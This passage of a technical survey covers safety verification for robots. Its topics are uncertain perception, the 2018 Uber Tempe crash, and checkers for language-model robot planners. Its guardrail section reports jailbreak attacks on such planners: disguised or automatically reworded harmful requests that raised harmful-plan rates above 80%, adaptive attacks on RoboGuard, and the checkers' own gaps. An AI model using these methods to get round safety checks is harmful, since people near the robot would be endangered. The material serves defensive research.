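On the other hand, true-or-false beliefs keep the model small, and they do not make the check invalid. If the engineer measures how often the detector is wrong at the chosen threshold, PRISM can calculate the consequences. The robot itself has less information to act on, though. There are three main alternatives:

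| Entry for "person in area" | Example | What the engineer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | false | a threshold and its error rates |
| Probability | 0.45 | calibrated scores, and a description of how errors depend on each other |
| Interval | 0.2 to 0.6 | limits that tests support |
| Explicit "unknown" | unknown | a rule for when to use it, and a plan for what to do then |

### Facts with a confidence and a source

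Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, propose to store a confidence and a source with each fact in a robot's knowledge graph, a knowledge base made up of simple statements about objects and their relations. Their example is a factory robot that fastens screws. A vision-language model (a neural network that processes images and text) supplies some of the facts, and design data supply others:

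- `screw_12` is a screw: vision-language model, 0.93.
- `screw_12` has thread size M3: vision-language model, 0.70.
- `hole_A` is a threaded hole: vision-language model, 0.88.
- `hole_A` has thread size M3: design data, 1.00.

The source helps an engineer trace a mistake and shows what a confidence of 1.00 depends on. The design data describe the product variant someone loaded into the system, so the fact about the hole is wrong if a different part is on the table.

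The planner then checks whether the screw fits the hole and gets the answer "True", without the 0.70 confidence score. Wickramarachchi and colleagues write that the planner can hold back facts with low confidence, but they set no threshold. The answer depends on three uncertain facts. If their scores are probabilities and the errors are independent, the probability that all three facts are right is 57 per cent. Independence is doubtful, however, because one network derives all three from the same camera images. Without that assumption, the probability can be anything from 51 to 70 per cent.

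In addition to using the answer, the robot limits the torque to 0.6 newton metres while it tightens the screw and stops if the torque rises too quickly, which may reveal a screw with the wrong thread. This limit comes from a table and the design data, so a camera error does not change it. The proposal includes only this worked example and reports no experiments.

### Ten missed frames

The TaxiNet model treated errors in successive images as independent, and this assumption can matter a lot. Suppose a detector misses a person in 5 per cent of frames, and the robot enters the area if the detector misses the person in ten frames in a row.

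| How misses are related | Probability of ten misses |
|---|---|
| Each frame is independent. | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| After a miss, the detector also misses the next frame 90 per cent of the time. | 1.9% |
| In 1 per cent of encounters the detector misses every frame. Other misses are independent. | 1.0% |
| A single cause, such as glare, decides all ten frames. | 5% |

The first figure is 0.05¹⁰ and the second is 0.05 × 0.9⁹. The detector misses 5 per cent of frames in all four cases, so a test on single, unrelated images cannot distinguish the cases.

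Izzo and colleagues gave the model checker the assumption in the first row. Their first theorem assumes that all sensory events and action feedbacks have independent probabilities. In the printed code for their own example, a vessel that explores two areas of sea, each area has a 10 per cent chance of bad weather in every round, regardless of earlier weather or the weather in the other area. Bad weather in both areas at once therefore has a probability of 1 per cent, and ten bad rounds in a row in one area have a probability of 1 in 10 billion. A real storm would probably cover both areas and last several rounds. Since the vessel uses twice as much fuel in bad weather and may move to the other area to avoid it, the model probably makes the mission look safer than it is.

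PRISM does not require independence. An engineer can add a variable for glare that can persist from one frame to the next and raises the miss rate while it lasts. The second theorem covers such a model. A percept in a LISA program can depend on the agent's other beliefs, but glare is normally not one of them, so the engineer would have to add it to the PRISM model. The engineer would also need data on how often glare occurs and how long it lasts, and the model would still omit any shared cause that nobody thought of.

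### How far a test can support a number

The 5 per cent miss rate must come from a test, and a finite test can only narrow it down to a range. Suppose the detector misses nobody in 3,000 independent trials. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.1 per cent this is about 5 per cent, and for higher rates it is less. The test therefore supports an upper limit on p of about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. After n clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/n.

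Frames from the same encounter are not independent trials. If the 3,000 frames come from 300 encounters and each encounter has its own lighting, the engineer may in the worst case have only 300 independent trials, which support a limit of 1 per cent.

To account for this limit, the engineer enters a range instead of a fixed probability, here from 0 to 0.1 per cent for missing a person throughout an encounter. In each state, the checker uses the value from the range that makes a violation most likely, which gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation over the whole run. It then repeats the calculation with the values that make a violation least likely to get a lower bound.

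For a robot with 500 encounters a year, the probability of at least one such miss is between 0 and 39 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). A model that used the observed miss rate of 0 would have given a probability of 0. To lower the upper limit to 1 per cent a year, the engineer would need about 150,000 test encounters without a miss. The range has the same 95 per cent confidence as the test and applies only to encounters like those in the test.

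### Chance and ignorance

A robot can also store "unknown" as a third value. It might accept "person" for scores above 0.8 and "no person" for scores below 0.01, and treat anything in between as unknown. It would also use "unknown" when the camera stops sending images. When the value is unknown, the plan can make the robot wait, look again or ask someone. However, the robot then stops more often, and the third value does not help if the detector gives a wrong answer with a high score.

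LISA's language distinguishes "no person" from a missing entry, but the translation to PRISM loses this distinction because it makes every belief true or false. Izzo lists adding a third value as future work and warns that it could make the models much larger. For 20 beliefs, the number of combinations would rise from about 1 million to 3.5 billion.

In all these examples, the knowledge base contains the statement "person in area". Its truth may be a matter of chance, and past data can support a probability for it. Past data cannot do this for a kind of object that the knowledge base lacks. Suppose it contains only persons, trolleys and cupboards, and a guide dog walks into the corridor. Many detectors return scores that add up to 1 over the classes they were trained on, so the result might be trolley 0.7, person 0.2 and cupboard 0.1, with no score for a dog. The knowledge base has no statement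 "dog ahead" to assign a probability to, and the PRISM model has no state in which a dog is present, so the calculated risk leaves dogs out.

An extra class called "other" solves part of the problem. If no unlisted object appears in 3,000 independent encounters, the engineer can conclude that such objects make up at most about 0.1 per cent of encounters in that building. But the engineer still does not know what the next unlisted object will be or how it will move, so a rule for "other" has to work for anything. The delivery robot's rule to stop when any obstacle is within 0.8 metres comes close, because it depends on a measured distance rather than a class. It still needs a scanner that detects the dog and an assumption about how fast the dog can run.

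## The 2018 Tempe crash: unstable object classification and a late warning

A car constantly passes close to people and vehicles that will stay out of its way, so it cannot stop for every nearby obstacle as the delivery robot does. Its software has to predict where each person or vehicle is going. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software's predictions of her path depended on how it classified her, and the classification kept changing.

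The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, in the investigation's public docket, describes the software.

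### From detection to impact

The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar to classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then assigned most objects a goal typical of their class and location, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It predicted an object's possible paths from this goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). If one of these paths crossed the car's own path, the car changed its plan.

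| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | drives at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | other | stands still | |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stands still | |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and moving along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stands still | |
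| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | other | stands still, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | | operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

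### Two rules that made a wrong class dangerous

Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate speed from a single position, so it usually predicted that Herzberg would stand still. This resembles the closed-world reading from the first section, except that the software replaced an unknown speed with zero. When the class lasted a little longer, the software had a short history again, but it combined this with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would move along the left lane, so neither prediction took her into the car's lane.

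Based on the NTSB's lane widths and positions, the pedestrian covered roughly 30 feet in the 5.6 seconds before impact, a brisk walk of about 1.7 metres per second. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left lane and the car was 74 metres away. If the software had assumed only that she would keep walking in the same direction at the same speed, it would have predicted a collision.

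Under the other rule, the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that the person would cross there, but only from their observed speed, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Losing the tracking history therefore also removed the software's only way to make up for the missing goal.

Mistaking a person with a bicycle for a vehicle is a classification error, and better training data might make it rarer. But even a perfect classifier would only have labeled the person a "pedestrian", and the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing at that place. The missing goal was an error in explicit knowledge, which training data for the classifier cannot fix. Uber later corrected it by adding the goal.

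Uber already knew that people cross outside crosswalks. Its operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies representing such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB's account is not quite consistent on this point. In one passage, the NTSB writes that because Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its analysis instead lists the wrong class and the missing goal as separate failures. Neither document explains how the lack of a crosswalk could have affected the class.

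### A second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the deceleration at more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber introduced this "action suppression" because the system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for them would be dangerous. The operator received no alert when the second began.

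After that second, the software applied the maximum permitted braking only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

The late prediction put the car in this last situation. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full permitted force, so stopping from 44.6 mph would have taken about 42 metres. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency, and less than 4 metres away when the alert sounded. It could therefore have stopped within Uber's limits until a little more than two seconds before impact.

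The Volvo's factory-fitted warning and emergency braking systems might have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. Even without a response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

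### What a check in advance could have found

Engineers could have checked the prediction rules without analysing the classifier. One property to check is that no change of class may remove a tracked object from the car's path. If the model lets the class change at any moment, as Dennis and colleagues let perceptions change at random, a model checker can find a violation in three steps:

1. The software classifies someone in the next lane as a pedestrian for several readings and predicts from her speed that she will cross in front of the car.
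2. The class changes to "other", and the software discards her earlier positions.
3. The software predicts that she will stand still in the next lane, and it no longer counts her as a possible obstacle.

However, the recorded drive in Tempe does not violate this property. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had never placed Herzberg on the car's path, so no change of class could remove her from it. The engineers would have needed a stronger property, for example that the software always predicts at least one path for each object, whatever its class, on which the object keeps its measured speed and direction. The recorded drive violates this stronger property several times.

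A simpler check would list every combination of object class and location and test whether the software assigns it a goal. This would have revealed that pedestrians away from crosswalks and "other" objects had no goal, but not that the goal for bicycles was too narrow, because the check only tests whether a goal exists.

A proof about the car's beliefs, like those about the nuclear inspection robot, would not have ruled out the first part of the failure. Suppose engineers had proved that the car never chooses a path on which it believes there is an obstacle. From first detection until 1.2 seconds before impact, the car met this requirement because it believed Herzberg was outside its path.

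In the last 1.2 seconds before impact, the car's software had determined that a collision was imminent. A property requiring the car to brake hard immediately once it had done so would have failed in any model that included action suppression. But Uber had deliberately chosen action suppression, so its engineers would probably have written a specification that allowed it. A property requiring the car only to slow down eventually would have held, as it did for Safe-ROS.

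No proof about the planner could have shown how often the classifier would reclassify a person with a bicycle, whether the operator would be watching, or how many false alarms a more cautious planner would cause. Software that predicts everyone will keep walking also brakes for people who are about to stop at the kerb. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

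### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data show no interaction at that time.

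The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB therefore named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, which the NTSB considered a possible reason for her decision to cross.

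Each car had a camera facing the operator, but Uber's supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the ban on phones. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB's "probable cause" does not assign blame or imply that the technical causes were minor. Either an attentive operator or a planner that kept its tracking history might have prevented the crash. But the operator's inattention was predictable. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially when the systems rarely fail, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber relied on her to handle emergencies that its software could not, and the software alerted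 her too late for anyone to respond. (A later section describes experiments on better warnings.) Correcting the prediction rules would have protected people in the road even when an operator looked away.

### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had changed the software and its supervision of operators:

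- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross anywhere.
- It brakes in an emergency without a delay, even if it can only reduce the force of the impact. The braking may also build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stay on.
- Two operators ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime if the one in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

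Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. The NTSB notes that the new version also contained other changes, so the simulation does not show which change would have saved her. Because the software classified her correctly, the simulation also did not test whether the car could now handle an object whose classification kept changing.

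Public authorities did less. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but had introduced no new requirements for other companies when the NTSB reported in November 2019. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018 asking developers for a plan against operator inattention, but applying for a permit remained voluntary. The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, require everyone who tests such cars on public roads to submit safety reports, and that it evaluate those reports. Companies are now supposed to report crashes to NHTSA, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

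### A school bus in Austin

In a January 2026 case, the false belief came from a person. A driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings that the car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and no crash occurred. Unlike Uber's software, the car stopped and requested confirmation before it acted, but it relied on a wrong answer. Software changes may not have solved Waymo's wider problem with school buses. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports from the agency's filing that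 in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether a software fix from a year earlier was adequate, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after that fix. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

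## Language-model planners checked against explicit safety rules

Designers of a robot that takes instructions in ordinary English do not know what people will ask of it. This makes their job harder than that of Uber's engineers, who wrote their car's prediction rules in advance and left out pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Many robots that take English instructions plan with a large language model, a neural network trained on text. If asked to check whether a door is closed, the model writes commands such as `goto(hall)` and `inspect(door_2)`. Nobody can verify a network this large, and users can prompt it to produce harmful plans.

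One response is to leave the planner unverified and check each plan before the robot acts. A separate checker compares the plan with explicit rules and with a scene graph, a knowledge base of the places and objects the robot has found and how they are connected. Unlike FEARL's rules, which refer to sensor readings, rules about a scene graph can refer to people, exits and knives, provided that the perception system has added the correct symbols to the graph.

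### RoboGuard: a model writes the rules, a program enforces them

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe a checker called RoboGuard. It works in five steps:

1. Before deployment, a designer gives a second language model a list of the robot's commands and a few general rules in English, such as "do not harm others".
2. During operation, this model receives the current scene graph. It never receives the user's instruction, so a user cannot argue with it.
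3. It reasons through the rules one by one and writes temporal-logic formulas for the scene. If the map contains a construction area, a rule about hazardous places might become □¬goto(construction_area).
4. A conventional program joins the formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. For the formula above, two states are enough: "no violation so far" and "violated".
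5. The program feeds the planner's commands into the automaton one at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the enforcing program satisfies the formulas whatever the planner proposes. They add that safety therefore depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant.

The algorithm printed in the paper returns the whole plan if it finds no violation, and only the safety formula if it finds one. A single forbidden command therefore removes all the harmless commands too, although the paper describes the program as following the user's plan as far as safety allows.

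The formulas refer to the robot's commands, not its position. To stop the robot from blocking an exit, for example, the model's instructions suggest the form □(goto(exit) ⇒ ◇¬goto(exit)), which means that a different command must come at some point after every command to go to the exit. A plan that ends with `goto(exit)` fails. Taken literally, though, the formula allows a plan that goes to the exit and then reports back to the user, because the last command is `answer`, even though the robot is still at the exit.

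In their experiments, Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both to plan and to write the formulas. They wrote 70 harmful requests, ten versions of each of seven behaviours such as driving into a person or blocking an exit, and tried each request in three simulated settings with randomly varied contents. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful plan.

| Form of the harmful request | Planner alone | With RoboGuard |
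|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Placed in a standard text that disguises the harm | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Reworded automatically until the planner complies | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Reworded automatically with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | | 5.2% |

The robot carried out all the harmless tasks, such as counting chairs. On a real four-wheeled robot, automatically reworded versions of 35 harmful requests all succeeded without RoboGuard, and none succeeded with it. Even if the 35 trials were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8 per cent for RoboGuard.

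In one real-world run, a robot was asked to find a person and collide with them. The scene graph contained no person at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and let the robot explore. It generated a formula that kept the robot away from the person only after the mapping software had added them to the scene graph.

### VIRF: a reasoner looks for unsafe states

Nobody reads RoboGuard's formulas before the robot uses them. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VIRF, a system whose rules an expert reviews in advance. VIRF stores these rules in an ontology, a set of formal definitions of kinds of things and their relations. The ontology uses a version of OWL 2, the Web Ontology Language, that limits what one can state so that the reasoner (the program that draws conclusions from the definitions) always finishes.

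An OWL definition can give necessary and sufficient conditions for belonging to a class. One of VIRF's classes of unsafe state contains every stove burner that is on and has bread on it. The reasoner assigns any burner that meets these conditions to the class, so an engineer does not have to program a search for such burners. Other definitions refer to materials, so a rule about metal covers both a fork and a screwdriver.

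To gather more rules, Wu and colleagues had a language model search about 40 safety documents and draft definitions, each with the sentences that supported it. An expert then accepted, corrected or rejected each draft. This produced 92 rules in two days, including rules on food hygiene and chemicals, which the benchmark they examined did not cover.

A plan goes through the following loop:

1. The language model proposes a plan for the user's request and the current scene graph.
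2. For each step, VIRF works out the state the step would lead to, and the reasoner tests whether anything in that state belongs to an unsafe class.
3. If nothing does, VIRF approves the plan.
4. If something does, VIRF turns the reasoner's proof into an explanation, and the planner uses it to revise the plan. This took 1.1 rounds on average.
5. If VIRF finds that information is missing, it asks the user and stores the reply as a fact. A wrong reply then does the same damage as a wrong camera reading, as with the school bus in Austin.

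Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on SafeAgentBench, a set of safe and unsafe household tasks in a simulator.

| Arrangement | Plans with hazardous actions | Tasks completed | Unsafe tasks not rejected | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
| Committee of language models | 7.6% | 57.3% | 28.6% | 18.9% |
| Planner with the rules in its instructions | 0.9% | 70.5% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
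| Reasoner that rejects without explaining | 0.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% |
| VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

Most of the improvement in safety came from listing the rules in the planner's instructions, which reduced hazardous plans from 11.9 to 0.9 per cent. The formal check removed the rest. Explaining why a plan had failed mainly made the robot more useful, because a planner told only that its plan had failed gave up on a third of the safe tasks.

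VIRF failed to reject 12.1 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but none of its plans counted as hazardous. This could happen if the planner sometimes answered a dangerous request with a harmless plan, for example by leaving out the dangerous step.

All these results depend on scene graphs that a person had corrected by hand, which Wu and colleagues used to test the reasoning separately from perception.

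### A metal bowl in the microwave

Suppose the ontology contains this definition, in the style of VIRF:

unsafe microwave = a microwave that is on and contains some object made of metal

Suppose a user asks for hot soup, and the planner proposes to put `bowl_1`, which is steel, into the microwave, close the door and switch the microwave on. Whether the safety check rejects this plan depends on the bowl's entry in the scene graph.

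| Recorded material of the steel bowl | Reasoner's result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| metal | The microwave is unsafe. | VIRF rejects the plan and explains why. The planner moves the soup to a ceramic dish. |
| unknown | The microwave belongs to a separate class, for running microwaves that contain something of unknown material. | VIRF asks the user. |
| no entry | No violation found. | The robot heats the steel bowl. |
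| ceramic | No violation found. | The robot heats the steel bowl. |

In the last two rows, the reasoner works correctly. It reports a violation only if one follows from its facts and definitions, and none follows without the fact that the bowl is metal.

Let K stand for everything in the knowledge base and ⊨ for "it follows that". Two different statements could support the robot's decision:

- Shown to be unsafe: K ⊨ the microwave is unsafe.
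- Shown to be safe: K ⊨ the microwave is not unsafe.

On the open-world reading, an unstated fact is unknown, so neither statement holds when the bowl's material has no entry. VIRF searches for the first statement and approves the plan if the search fails. When a fact is missing altogether, this has the same effect as the closed-world reading, which Wu and colleagues chose OWL to avoid. The open-world reading protects the robot only where a definition explicitly covers missing information, as the class for unknown materials does.

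VIRF's perception software has to list a material for every object it detects but can label the material "unknown", so the case in the third row should be rare for a bowl. It is more likely for an object the software never lists, such as a steel spoon submerged in the soup.

Proving the second statement would require much more knowledge. The scene graph would have to specify that its list of the microwave's contents is complete and that each listed object consists only of certain materials. The ontology would have to specify that none of these materials is metal. A camera cannot see into the soup, so a robot that required such a proof would hardly ever use the microwave. An engineer could require it for a few severe hazards and accept "no violation found" for the others. But even a proven conclusion that the action is safe would be false if the camera had recorded the steel bowl as ceramic.

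Wu and colleagues also tested VIRF with deliberately introduced perception errors, such as an object recorded as both plastic and metal, or a liquid of unknown type. VIRF asked a question every time. The scene graph itself reveals these errors because it contains a contradiction or information marked as unknown, but it would not reveal a single wrong entry that is consistent with all the others.

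### Routes, motion and language models as judges

RoboGuard checks only the list of commands, which may not name every place the robot passes through. If the only route to the laboratory leads through a construction area, the plan `goto(laboratory)` satisfies □¬goto(construction_area) even though the robot will drive through that area. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault in two of 14 test cases that combined RoboGuard with its usual planner, although the formula was correct in both. In five other cases, the checker returned an error instead of a verdict because the planner's `inspect` command had a more complicated argument than the checker expected. The researchers designed the cases themselves, so these numbers do not show how often the faults occur in practice.

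GARV replaces each command with the events it can cause. An engineer writes an "action contract", which states the routes a command may take and any movement it implies. GARV then searches all combinations of the robot's location, the monitor's state and the current position in the plan. A plan of three commands has four positions, counting the start and the end, so with a map of 100 regions and a monitor with two states there are at most 100 × 2 × 4 = 800 combinations. In tests on maps of that size, the search took about two milliseconds or less.

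GARV certifies a plan only if every permitted route is safe. If two routes are equally short and one crosses the construction area, GARV does not certify the plan, even if the navigation software currently happens to choose the safe one. GARV can suggest a safe route, but this helps only if the engineer can make the navigation software follow it.

GARV may be unnecessary for a plain ban on one region. Das and colleagues compared it with deleting the region from the map and finding the shortest remaining path, and the results matched in all 90 tests. GARV is more useful for rules about order, such as entering a region only after passing a checkpoint. All its guarantees assume that the map and the contract are correct, and the experiments involved no physical robot.

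*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) checks the robot's movement. The researchers started with recordings of people steering robots along pavements by remote control. These contained only acceptable driving, so the researchers altered them to produce bad examples, for instance by making the robot crowd a pedestrian. A search program then looked for a formula that separates the good examples from the bad ones. The resulting formula has 17 clauses in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for measured quantities. One clause is □(clearance ≥ 0.48 metres). EvoPlan tests the planned path against the formula before the robot moves, tests the measured motion while it moves, and replans after a violation.

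The learned limits describe how people drove, not how quickly a robot can stop. A clearance of 0.48 metres is much less than the 1.38 metres the ground robot in the earlier example needed when a person walked towards it. In five simulated missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians, EvoPlan's robot collided once, when a dense group left it no acceptable new path in the time available. The tests on a real robot do not settle how well the formula works, because in those tests a simpler monitor with a fixed one-metre clearance triggered replanning.

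*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) proposes RuleGraph, a system in which language models check plans as well as write them. The system uses one prompt to split the instruction into parts and another to judge whether each part is legitimate in context. It forms a goal from the legitimate parts, writes a separate plan for each relevant rule, and merges the plans step by step until one plan satisfies all the rules. The model that acts as judge at each stage never sees the planner's justification, so a persuasive argument cannot influence its verdict. Conventional code tests only whether the actions are physically possible.

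This design suits instructions that mix harmless and harmful requests, such as putting an oven mitt on the counter and leaving the oven on with its door open. Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 instructions, most of them mixed. RuleGraph handled 81 correctly and let no harmful plans through, while RoboGuard handled 16 correctly and let 9 through. RuleGraph also completed 40 out of 40 entirely harmless instructions.

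No theorem supports these results. If the 97 instructions were independent trials, the true rate of harmful plans could still be as high as 3 per cent. GPT-4o was both the planner and the judge, so the judge may miss the same hazards as the planner.

| System | What it checks | What does the checking | Meaning of "no violation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | list of commands | automaton | The commands satisfy the generated formulas. |
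| VIRF | predicted state after each step | OWL reasoner | No state provably belongs to a listed unsafe class. |
| GARV | events on all permitted routes | exhaustive search | No permitted route breaks the formula, if the map and contract are right. |
| EvoPlan | planned path and measured motion | monitor for numerical limits | The path and the motion so far stay within the learned limits. |
| RuleGraph | goal and plan | language models | The models judged the plan acceptable. |

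### Errors in the unproved steps

RoboGuard's proof does not cover the translation from English into formulas. When Taheri and colleagues ran RoboGuard themselves, it let through 4 of the 70 original harmful requests, as well as the 9 mixed instructions. They traced every one of these harmful plans to a wrong formula. For the oven, the model had written □¬switchoff(oven), which forbids the robot to turn the oven off, so the enforcing program would have accepted a plan that left the oven running and rejected one that made it safe.

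In another case, the user asked for a carbon monoxide detector to be moved from its outlet to a shelf. The model wrote formulas that prohibited switching the detector off but not removing it, and even required it to end up on the shelf. This is puzzling because, in the original design, this model never receives the user's instruction.

These counts come from the designers of a competing system, who wrote the 97 instructions to expose this kind of weakness. They also understate the number of wrong formulas, because a formula that is too strict, or wrong about something no plan touched, does not allow a harmful plan. Simple rules lead to fewer errors. On the four maps that Das and colleagues used, the model wrote the intended ban on the construction area every time. Making the model reason step by step also helps. Without this, the share of successful attacks in one of Ravichandran and colleagues'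 tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. A newer model is not necessarily better. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced GPT-4o, 7 of the 70 requests got through.

FRET, the tool used for Safe-ROS, reduces this risk by accepting only sentences with fixed slots. This is practical when an engineer writes a single requirement in advance, but not when a robot needs rules for each new room.

Even correctly translated rules may be incomplete. Wu and colleagues concede that, without a suitable rule, their system, VIRF, would not identify putting a cat in a microwave as unsafe. They expect general rules, such as one about living organisms, to cover most such cases. In their experiments, the share of hazardous plans depended heavily on the rules. VIRF combines hand-written rules with rules from documents, and they tested each set alone with the same reasoner. Hazardous plans made up 1.0 per cent with one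 set and 11.0 per cent with the other. The higher rate was almost the same as with no checker.

Nukapotula and colleagues tested EvoPlan's formula, which uses learned limits, in a simulator. It flagged 51.8 per cent of 1,696 contacts between robots and people, and 22.3 per cent of the periods without contact.

The scene graph also contains errors. On 30 simulated scenes, VIRF's perception software reached an accuracy of 76.3 per cent. Wu and colleagues chose it over a faster alternative with an accuracy of 35.8 per cent because they consider an overlooked hazard worse than a false alarm. The chosen software takes almost three minutes per scene, and someone may move the bowl in that time. The main test used corrected scene graphs, so VIRF's figure of 0 per cent hazardous plans does not account for these errors.

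### What a small checked layer achieves

Wu and colleagues describe VIRF as a tool for reducing risk, not eliminating it. By that standard, there is a good case for a small checked layer even if its inputs are unreliable. Once the rule □¬goto(construction_area) is in place, RoboGuard blocks the command to go to the construction area, however the user words the request. The planner's own training did not provide this protection, and automatic rewording raised the share of harmful plans from 1.3 to 92.3 per cent. RoboGuard thus prevents failures in which a user talks the planner into breaking a rule that the checker already has.

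The remaining failures come from the parts that nobody has proved. As far as the experiments show, the automaton never accepted a plan that broke its formula, but the formula was sometimes wrong, or the plan did not mention where the robot would drive. More work on the proof would not have prevented any of these failures, but reviewing the formulas might have, because a person can see the mistake in □¬switchoff(oven). RoboGuard leaves no time for such a review, whereas VIRF has an expert review drafted rules before the robot uses them.

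The share of safe tasks a system refuses depends on its design. VIRF refused 20.2 per cent of safe tasks, but its planner alone refused 16.5 per cent, so the checker added less than four percentage points. That increase is reasonable given that the checker removes the hazardous plans. A checker that only rejects plans doubles the planner's refusals. RoboGuard refused none of the harmless tasks in its designers' tests, but these were requests like finding a place to sit, which rarely conflict with a safety rule. When instructions mixed harmless and harmful requests, it usually failed to deliver the harmless part.

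RuleGraph's results show that a checker can do well on such tests without any proof, but not that formal enforcement is unnecessary. An untried wording could still mislead a language-model judge, whereas an automaton gives the same verdict on a command however the user phrased the request. The two methods could also be combined, with a language model separating the harmless parts of an instruction from the harmful ones and a conventional program enforcing reviewed rules on the resulting plan. Neither method would keep the robot from heating a steel bowl that its camera had recorded as ceramic.

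## Telling human supervisors what the robot is unsure of

VIRF asks the user when its scene graph marks a fact as unknown. Language models provide no such mark and often give a wrong action a high score, so a robot that plans with one needs another way to decide when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which has the robot ask a person whenever more than one possible next action passes a calibrated threshold.

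### One ambiguous instruction

In the main example, a kitchen robot sees a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, and the user asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave. KnowNo then takes four steps:

1. A language model receives the request and a list of the objects in view, and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
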